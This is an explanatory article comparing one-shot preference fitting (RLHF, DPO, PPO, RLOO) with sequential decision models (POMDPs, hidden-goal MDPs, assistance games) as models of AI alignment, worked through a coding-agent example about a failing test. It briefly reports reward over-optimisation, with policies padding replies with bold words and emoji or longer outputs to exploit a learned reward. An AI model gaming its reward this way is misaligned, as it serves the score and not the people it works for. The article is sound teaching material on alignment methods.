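# One-Shot Preference Fitting and Sequential Decision-Making as Models of AI Alignment

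## What are the two framings?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. For assistants built on large language models, researchers model this problem mathematically in two ways. One-shot preference fitting trains a system so that each individual reply scores well under a reward that its developers learned beforehand from people's comparisons of replies. The sequential framing treats the assistant's interaction with a user as a series of decisions, in which an early decision can both change the situation that later ones start from and reveal what the user wants.

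A developer might write to a coding agent, "The export test is failing, please fix it." The test expects dates in the form 31/12/2026, but the program now writes 2026-12-31. Changing either the export function or the test would make the test pass. The developer wants the function repaired if someone broke it, but wants the test updated if the team switched formats on purpose last week.

One-shot preference fitting treats the message as a prompt and scores each possible reply (repair the function, rewrite the test, ask which is meant). The scores come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would judge a reply to be, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the people whose comparisons trained the reward model mostly took a failing test to mean broken code, repairing the function scores highest. Asking can also score highest if those people preferred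 a clarifying question.

Under the sequential framing, the agent cannot observe which of the two jobs the developer has in mind, and the message is its first piece of evidence. The agent can look for more evidence in the repository's history, ask the developer, or make an edit and see how the developer reacts. Asking a question is useful to the extent that it improves the edit that follows.

### The vocabulary of decisions

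Both accounts use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; the coding agent's policy is its language model. A reward is a numerical score for an action in the situation where the agent took it. In this example, a correct fix earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

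The simplest decision problem that fits the example is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent sees a context, picks one action and collects one reward. The episode then ends, and the action has no effect on the next context. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary preference training as a problem of this kind, in which the prompt is the context and the entire reply is the action.

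In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action affects the next situation as well as the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the condition that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. For the coding agent, a state might be the contents of the repository plus the conversation so far, and an edit leads to a state with different files. A whole run of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is

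$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which outcomes count. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.6. A policy that optimises only the immediate step, as when $\gamma = 0$, is myopic. Setting $H = 1$ turns the MDP back into a contextual bandit, which is why *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) calls preference fine-tuning a "degenerate" MDP.

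The definition of a step is partly a matter of choice. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that each token can equally be treated as an action, with the text so far as the state. This gives an MDP with perhaps hundreds of steps, but each new state is always the old text plus the new token, and no one responds until the reply is finished. In a conversation, the user's words arrive between the agent's turns, and the agent does not control them. "One-shot" therefore means one exchange, regardless of the number of tokens.

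An agent in an MDP can see the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it must infer part of the state from observations. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models ambiguous requests, including coding tasks, this way. The state has three components: the true specification of the task, the user's current intent state (which parts of the goal the user has revealed, refined or left implicit), and the conversation history. The assistant sees only the history. At each turn it sends a message and may signal that it is ready to commit to the task. Until it commits, the user replies and the intent state changes.

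In place of the hidden fact the agent has a belief, a probability distribution over the possibilities. Say the coding agent starts at 60% for a broken function and 40% for an outdated test. It then reads the repository's log and finds an entry from last week, "switch export to ISO dates". Suppose the log would contain such an entry 80% of the time if the test is outdated and 20% of the time if the function is broken. Bayes' rule gives

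$$P(\text{outdated test})=\frac{0.4\times 0.8}{0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.2}\approx 0.73.$$

Reading the log has reversed the favourite, although no file changed. A good policy for such a problem must therefore depend on the history as well as the present state of the files. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about assistants whose users have hidden goals.

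The remaining term is action value, written $Q_\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. (In a POMDP the belief replaces the state.) Before the agent reads the log, repairing the function at once has a value of 0.6. Suppose asking the developer a question has an immediate reward of −0.1, because it tries the developer's patience, and the developer answers truthfully. That immediate reward is the lowest of any available action, but if the agent then makes the edit the developer names, the action value of asking is $-0.1 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.85$. If the agent's policy is instead to repair the function whatever the answer, the action value of asking is only $-0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.47$.

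A real agent isn't given these numbers. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask for clarification, estimates them by playing episodes out. The training environment holds the policy constant and samples several continuations from the same history and hidden goal. The agent asks in some and proceeds in others, and the outcomes show which choice was better.

### Four differences under one label

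The phrase "one-shot versus sequential" mixes together at least four distinctions, and they come apart in practice.

The most obvious difference between the two framings is the number of steps, but it doesn't fully distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues give passing unit tests as a typical reward for agents that act over many steps. An agent trained on that reward may well take dozens of steps, but its objective is fully specified before it starts and leaves no room for uncertainty about what the user wants. In the export example, it would receive full reward for either edit.

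The framings also differ in whether the system learns what people want once, before deployment, or keeps learning while it works. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a common two-phase practice in which developers first learn a reward model and then optimise a system against it. Kaufmann and colleagues present a looser version that alternates between collecting labels and training the policy, so that learning continues throughout training. In both cases, this learning has ended by the time the developer with the failing test uses the model. The deployed model can still react to what that developer types, but it can no longer revise the reward it was trained on.

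The two framings also give the human different roles. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast preference training, where the human is an "exogenous source of feedback", with assistance games, where human and assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows at first. In a coding task, they suggest, the unknown part of the reward could be a set of test cases that the solution should pass. Fern and colleagues take a position in between, putting the human inside the task but modeling them as a part of the environment that follows a given rule. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, insist that the human must choose their own actions, because only then do they have a reason to teach. For example, a developer is teaching in this sense when they add "we changed the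 date format last week" to a request, knowing that the agent will use it.

Finally, preferences may be fixed or changeable. Most of the sequential models mentioned so far have fixed ones. The reward parameters in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are static, and the goal in Fern and colleagues stays constant throughout an episode. Dai and colleagues let the user's expressed intent develop, but the true task stays the same. By contrast, the dynamic-reward MDP in Carroll and colleagues lets the way the user evaluates outcomes change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does. It is not always clear whether a case calls for this. If the agent's question reminds the developer about the new format, and the developer says "oh, then update the test", one modeller will say that the developer changed their mind and another that they had wanted the right format all along.

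*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) mixes the two framings. As in other bandit problems, no state carries over between choices, but a human acts through the robot while still learning what they like.

| Set-up | Steps | When the system learns preferences | Place of the human | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on single replies | One | Before deployment | Outside, comparing replies | Fixed |
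| Preference training on whole conversations | Many | Before deployment | Outside, comparing conversations | Fixed |
| Hidden-goal MDP | Many | During the task | Inside, following a given rule | Fixed within an episode |
| Assistance game | Many | During the task | Inside, choosing actions | Fixed |
| Assistive bandit | Many rounds, no state carried over | During the task | Inside, choosing actions | Fixed, but the human is still discovering them |
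| Dynamic-reward MDP | Many | Not part of the model | Inside, as part of the changing state | Changeable |

Preference training on whole conversations, the method that Lang and colleagues propose, is the row most likely to cause confusion because it is sequential in its steps but one-shot in the other three columns. Their reason for lengthening the horizon also applies to the export example. When a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, a rater who sees only its clarifying question can hardly tell whether asking was better than answering, since that depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it.

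### Where the two traditions came from

The mathematics of turning comparisons into scores dates back at least to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats the chance of preferring one item to another as a logistic function of their difference in reward. By 2009 Yue and Joachims were writing about dueling bandits, where a learner tries two options at a time and observes only which one is preferred. Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, introduced it independently. Because numerical rewards are hard to write down correctly, this approach lets a system infer its objective from judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one".

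Those judgements often covered many steps of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper researchers usually cite as the start of the modern method, applied it to continuous control, where a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The one-shot framing came later with language models, where a prompt and a complete reply made a natural unit to compare. Kaufmann and colleagues think this one-shot, or bandit, view appeals mainly because there are no unknown dynamics to explore, which allows simpler training methods.

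One of the sequential tradition's two roots is planning under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for POMDPs from operations research into AI, and Fern and colleagues later applied POMDPs to assistance. One of their test assistants watched a computer user click through directories, guessed which folder the user was heading for, and offered shortcuts to it.

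The other root is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998 and Ng and Russell developed in 2000. It infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The retrospective *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes the naive alignment plan that people built on this, which was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer a reward function for human values from it, and train an AI to maximise that function. As in preference fitting, the reward is learned first and optimised later, but it is learned from behaviour instead of comparisons.

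Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a less obvious fault in inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there to learn. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does. The researchers therefore made the human a player in the game, and assistance games developed from that idea.

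### Why agents made the choice pressing

The bandit model left out little that mattered while language models mostly answered questions in text, but that changed once they could use tools. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into text and structured actions, such as a search or a command, which either fetch information or alter the environment. In their formalism, text alone does not change the environment. Dai and colleagues would disagree, at least for messages to a user, because in their model a question can change the user's intent state. Their model seems to describe the export case better, since asking the user a question there changes no file but determines which file the agent should change.

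Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, doubt that methods developed for conversation will be adequate for systems that take actions inside people's work. They argue that an output that pleases a developer now can make the joint work go worse later, for instance by encouraging too much reliance on the assistant. Theirs is a position paper that grew out of a workshop, and it does not test this argument. But as Laidlaw and colleagues stress, treating the human as a participant means that training requires a model of how people respond to the assistant's actions, and an assistant trained with a poor model may do badly with real users.

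An early guess matters more in a longer task, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the coding agent decides that the function is broken when the team had changed the format deliberately. It restores the old format, finds that two other modules now fail, adapts them, and changes the documentation to match. A reviewer who compared single steps might well approve every step after the first, because each responds competently to the state of the repository at that point.

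## How does one-shot preference fitting work?

One-shot preference fitting starts from a language model that developers have already trained to answer requests by imitating good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the two phases that usually follow. The developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of replies, then train the model to produce replies that score highly on that reward without moving far from the starting model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The starting model also serves as the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

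### From comparisons to a reward

For each prompt $x$, the developers sample two replies from the reference policy and ask a person which is better. They ask for a comparison because, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out, annotators find it easier to compare answers than to give absolute scores. The Bradley–Terry model then supplies the link between comparisons and rewards:

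$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward $r$ is unknown, so the developers choose the one that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the reply that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost.

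In the failing export test, the two candidate replies are to repair the function or to ask which format the team wants. Suppose 100 people compare them and 73 prefer the question. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\log(73/27)\approx 1$. Only the difference matters, so we can set the reward for repairing to 0 and the reward for asking to about 1. If all 100 had preferred the question, a larger difference would always fit better, so there would be no finite best estimate.

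A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every prompt and reply, rather than fitting each pair separately. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Developers commonly train on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

### The objective and its solution

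With the reward in hand, the developers look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. For one prompt it is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Some penalty is necessary because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, and the reward model can be badly wrong about the rest. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that fill their replies with bold words and emoji because the learned reward is higher for such replies.

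This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y)=\beta\big(\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective for that prompt into

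$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with the probability of each reply multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model repairs the function 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time, and $\beta=0.5$. Asking has a reward of 1, so its weight is $0.2\times e^{2}\approx 1.48$. Repairing has a reward of 0, so its weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by the total, 2.28, gives a policy that asks 65% of the time. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

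| Policy | Chance of asking | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reference model as it is | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Closed-form solution | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Always ask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always asking earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels the whole gain. The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$, which the developers choose. With the same 73 rater votes, the best policy asks 29% of the time when $\beta=2$ and almost always when $\beta=0.1$.

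The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute for two replies, but nobody can compute it over every possible text, so developers need another way to reach $\pi^*$. The older way is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely in small steps.

### Direct preference optimisation

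Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both $Z(x)$ and the separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When the expression for $r$ above goes into that difference, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, define an implicit reward

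$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising the same loss as before with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the example, the implicit reward under the closed-form policy is $0.5\log(0.65/0.2)\approx 0.59$ for asking and $0.5\log(0.35/0.8)\approx -0.41$ for repairing. The difference is again 1, which predicts that 73% of people prefer the question.

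Each training step raises the log-probability of the winning reply and lowers that of the losing one. The step is larger the more the implicit reward favors the losing reply. At the solution above, the 73 pairs in which asking won each have a weight of 0.27, and the 27 pairs in which repairing won each have a weight of 0.73. Training stops there because the two groups' updates cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73).

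Writing the reward in this form doesn't limit which preferences it can represent. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same comparisons and lead to the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward is equivalent in this sense to one in the DPO form. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

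The two routes share an optimum but can behave differently during training. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO keeps scoring fresh replies from the current policy. Lambert reports that DPO and its variants do slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm usually matters less than the data. DPO also tends to make both replies in a pair less likely, especially the losing one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain why this should happen in *From r to Q*. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own replies, equals minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers often train the reference model on the winning replies, and then the average for those replies falls too. Some of the lost probability may go to replies that nobody compared.

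### Why this is a bandit, even token by token

The derivation involves only one prompt. Wu and colleagues define the problem as a contextual bandit in which each prompt comes from a fixed distribution, independently of the policy's earlier actions. The action value of a reply is therefore just its reward. In the earlier example, asking the developer had an action value of 0.85 because of the correct edit that followed, but a bandit problem includes no later edit. If raters score a question highly because they expect it to lead to a better result, their expectation enters $r$ as a fixed number, and training never checks it against what the user says next.

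The same training also has a token-level reading, with each token as an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets it out as a Markov decision process:

$$s_t=(x,y_{<t}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=(x,y_{\le t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ includes that token. The reward is zero for every token except the one that marks the end of the reply, which receives the reward for the whole text. Rewards are not discounted, so they add up to $r(x,y)$. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. Each policy therefore has the same expected reward whether a reply is treated as one action or as a sequence of tokens, and the KL penalty can also be written as a sum over tokens.

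This process has many steps, but the policy knows the transition rule in advance and sees the entire state, so nothing is hidden from it. If the coding agent believes at the start of its reply that the test is outdated with probability 0.4, writing 200 tokens gives it no new evidence about that, though it may reason its way to a better conclusion from what it already has. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, notes that in multi-turn tasks, feedback from the environment also enters the text, and the transitions are no longer deterministic.

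The token-level reading is still useful for working out which part of a reply earned the reward. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO, though derived for whole replies, also fits a reward for each token, namely $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$. They tested this by taking a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer of 38,000 dollars and changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards changed at the two errors and stayed nearly the same for the other words, even though the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They inspected these examples by eye and used a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

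Rafailov and colleagues also searched for more probable replies by keeping the five most probable partial texts at each step. This raised the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-preferred one, by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries grew very long and the win rate fell, a sign that the search had begun to exploit flaws in the learned reward. This search is a form of planning, but only over the model's own words. Rafailov and colleagues name the single-turn bandit formulation as a reason why teaching models to converse interactively has been hard.

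### What the model assumes

The recipe produces a policy that is good for users only if several assumptions hold, and the equations state just some of them.

The most visible feature of one-shot preference fitting is that a reply has no effect on later prompts. A model can still answer in the middle of a conversation, since a prompt can contain everything said so far. But training takes that history as given, whereas in use the model's own earlier replies helped to produce it. If the coding agent restores the old date format and two other modules fail, the developer's next message will be about those modules. One-shot training would treat that message as another prompt drawn independently of the agent's reply.

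The recipe also assumes that one fixed reward $r$ generated all the comparisons, so preferences cannot change during use, and disagreement between people looks like noise. Suppose 73 of the 100 raters always want a question and the other 27 never do. The fitted reward is the same as if all 100 preferred the question 73% of the time. Wu and colleagues relax part of this by also studying a general preference model, which gives each pair of replies its own probability and needs no underlying score. It can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The comparisons are still between single replies to independent prompts.

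Raters also need to see the information that determines which reply is better. A person comparing two replies about the export test sees only the developer's message and the replies, not the repository's log entry about the new format or the result of the edit. The rater can therefore prefer a reply that only looks right, and might judge differently after seeing the whole conversation.

Finally, the rater and the user have to want the same thing. Someone who is paid to compare replies loses nothing by preferring a clarifying question, because the developer is the one who has to answer it.

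### The case for fitting single replies

Developers accept these assumptions partly because preference data is cheap to collect. Each comparison takes one prompt, two replies and one verdict, and developers can store and reuse it for other models. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the standard recipe, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. In most popular datasets today, another language model judges the replies.

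One-shot training also needs no model of the user, only a score for the reply. Training on longer interactions requires a person or program to write the user's next message, and Laidlaw and colleagues' warning about poor models of human behaviour applies to either. One-shot training also gives the system no reward for steering what the user asks next.

Another advantage is that the training signal has low variance, meaning it is fairly steady from one sample to the next. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO was designed for systems that start from random behaviour and produce wildly varying outcomes, a problem preference training mostly doesn't have. PPO therefore trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate the value of every partial reply, which reduces variance but introduces bias. A pretrained language model has less variance to reduce, because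 it already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. When Ahmadian and colleagues turned down PPO's variance reduction, the reward rose steadily, and the setting with the least bias performed best. PPO's safeguard against overly large updates took effect less than 5% of the time.

They then treated the entire reply as one action. Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several replies to a prompt and compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others, so it needs no critic. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), using Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. The figures are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply.

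| Method | Unit of action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Whole reply | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | Whole reply | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Whole reply | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The fairest test of the unit of action compares REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient, which are otherwise similar. Treating the whole reply as one action wins by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, so "matched or slightly beat" is a reasonable summary. The much larger gap to PPO on Llama is harder to interpret, because PPO's replies there averaged about 16 tokens against RLOO's 61, which suggests that run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgments without checking them against people's, and they did not study what happens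 when a policy over-exploits its reward model. Their results show that a critic for half-finished replies was not worth using when the reward came only at the end. They do not count against the sequential framing, because no user responded in any of these runs.

Later work has mostly refined this picture. Developers often take several training steps on one batch of replies, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated them. To correct for this, they weight each reply by its new probability divided by its old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the reply's tokens. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the common token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-reply objective. The token-level objective in effect replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the tokens' small changes. If each of 200 tokens has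 become 0.1% more likely, the true ratio is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. If each has become 1% more likely, the true ratio is 7.3 and the approximation gives 3. The token-level method is therefore sound while the policy stays close to the one that generated the batch.

Lambert describes two responses to the problems that token ratios cause in long replies and very large models. Group Sequence Policy Optimization computes one length-adjusted ratio per reply, because the reward also applies to the whole reply. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization keeps the token ratios but caps them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a major part of training models to reason, replaces the learned reward with a check on the final answer. It doesn't fit preferences, but it is still a contextual bandit when the model gives one answer to one problem.

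The framing also comes with statistical guarantees, which have become stronger. In ordinary bandit problems, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable objective takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao and colleagues proved that with the KL penalty, a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough when $\varepsilon$ is small, and that no algorithm can do better in general. At this rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the data instead of a hundred times. Their method needs a reference policy with good coverage, meaning that its replies are varied enough for a reward fitted to them to be accurate on other replies too.

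Wu and colleagues obtained the same rate with a simpler procedure that always uses the current best estimate and adds no bonus for exploring uncertain replies. This works because the penalty keeps every candidate policy near the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, no reply's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ that factor is about 7, so the policy keeps sampling every kind of reply that the reference model would give.

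These guarantees assume that the true reward or preference model is among the candidates the learner considers, and they measure success by the raters' preferences, even if the user wanted something else. They also weaken as the KL penalty shrinks. The bound that Wu and colleagues prove for learning during data collection contains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now omit the KL penalty, and the faster rate no longer applies without it.

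## How does the sequential framing work?

In one-shot preference fitting, the user's next message doesn't depend on the assistant's last reply. In sequential models, each of the assistant's actions affects what happens later. In the simplest sequential model, the assistant knows the goal. In a richer model, it doesn't know the goal and must infer it from the user's actions. In the richest, the assistance game, the user can also choose actions knowing that the assistant will infer the goal from them.

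### A known goal

Suppose the coding agent already knows that the developer wants the export function repaired. A quick patch gives an immediate reward of 1 but leaves the code so tangled that the agent completes the developer's next request only half the time. A cleaner repair takes longer and gives a reward of 0.8, but the next request then succeeds 90% of the time. If that success is worth 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the patch has an action value of $1+0.95\times 0.5\approx 1.48$ and the cleaner repair has one of $0.8+0.95\times 0.9\approx 1.66$. The cleaner repair has the higher value, but a myopic agent would choose the patch because its immediate reward is larger.

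The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation. For a goal $g$, the best achievable total reward from state $s$ is

$$V_g(s)=\max_a\Big[R_g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_g(s'\mid s,a)\,V_g(s')\Big].$$

The user appears only in the transition function $P_g$. Fern and colleagues explain that each transition includes both the change caused by the assistant's action and the user's response to it, which follows a fixed policy for the goal $g$. For the assistant, the user's behavior is therefore another source of randomness in how the state changes.

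### A hidden goal

Real users rarely tell the assistant their goal $g$. In the hidden-goal MDP that Fern and colleagues define, the user draws a goal from a known distribution at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal. The paper describes this as a collection of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one per goal, where the assistant cannot observe which one it is in.

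It can work out the odds, though. When the user takes action $u$ in state $s$, the assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have done so:

$$P(g\mid \text{history},u)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(g\mid \text{history})\,\pi(u\mid s,g),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inference depends entirely on $\pi$, the user's policy. Fern and colleagues allow any policy, however foolish, as long as the assistant knows it or can learn it. A common choice in later work is a noisily rational user, who takes better actions more often:

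$$\pi(u\mid s,g)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,u;g)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the user acts at random, and when $\beta$ is large the user almost always takes the best action. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty in the previous section.

In the earlier example, the agent gives 40% probability to an outdated test. If the developer then opens the test file, we can assign that action a value of 1 for a developer who wants the test updated and 0 for one who wants the function repaired, with the values reversed for opening the function's file. The agent's belief in an outdated test rises to 64% with $\beta=1$ and to 93% with $\beta=3$. The developer did the same thing in both cases, so an agent that assumes the user is more careful than they are will become too confident.

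The best action maximises expected total reward under the current belief, including the benefit of knowing more later. Finding that action is hard in general, but Fern and colleagues found a useful special case that needs no planning. In this case, the assistant offers help at each step, such as a shortcut to a folder. A competent user always accepts a useful offer, which earns a reward of 1, and can ignore a useless one without penalty. The assistant rules out every goal that the user's actions contradict and makes the offer most likely to be useful for the remaining goals. Each rejected offer at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. With 16 equally likely folders, the user therefore rejects at most four offers. The result relies on wrong offers carrying no penalty, which is true of shortcuts but not of most edits to someone's code.

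### The assistance game

The user in a hidden-goal MDP reveals the goal only by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second decision-maker. Their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, now usually called an assistance game, is a tuple

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^A\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of world states, which both players see.
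- $A^H$ and $A^A$ are the actions open to the human and the assistant.
- $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^A)$ gives the probability of the next state.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, $\theta$, stays fixed, and only the human observes it.
- $R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the starting distribution, which both players know, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

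At each step both players see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises

$$J(\pi^H,\pi^A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The reward function $R$ has no term for the human's teaching or the assistant's learning. Both are worth doing only because an assistant that knows $\theta$ earns more reward for itself and the human.

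The assistant's belief $b$ about $\theta$ follows Bayes' rule as before:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t\mid s_t,b_t;\theta).$$

The human's policy now depends on $b_t$. A developer who thinks the agent has misunderstood will act differently from one who thinks it has understood, and the agent should account for this when interpreting what the developer does.

### Why the belief is enough

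Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of policies doesn't require an endless series of beliefs, in which the assistant has a belief about $\theta$, the human has a belief about the assistant's belief, and so on. For every CIRL game there is a single-agent POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states in which, for any pair of policies in the game, some policy earns the same expected reward.

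The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action listed for the true $\theta$. The coordinator is therefore a single agent whose only uncertainty is about $\theta$. Any pair of policies can be turned into coordinator instructions, and the players can follow such instructions without an actual coordinator, because each can work them out from what both have seen.

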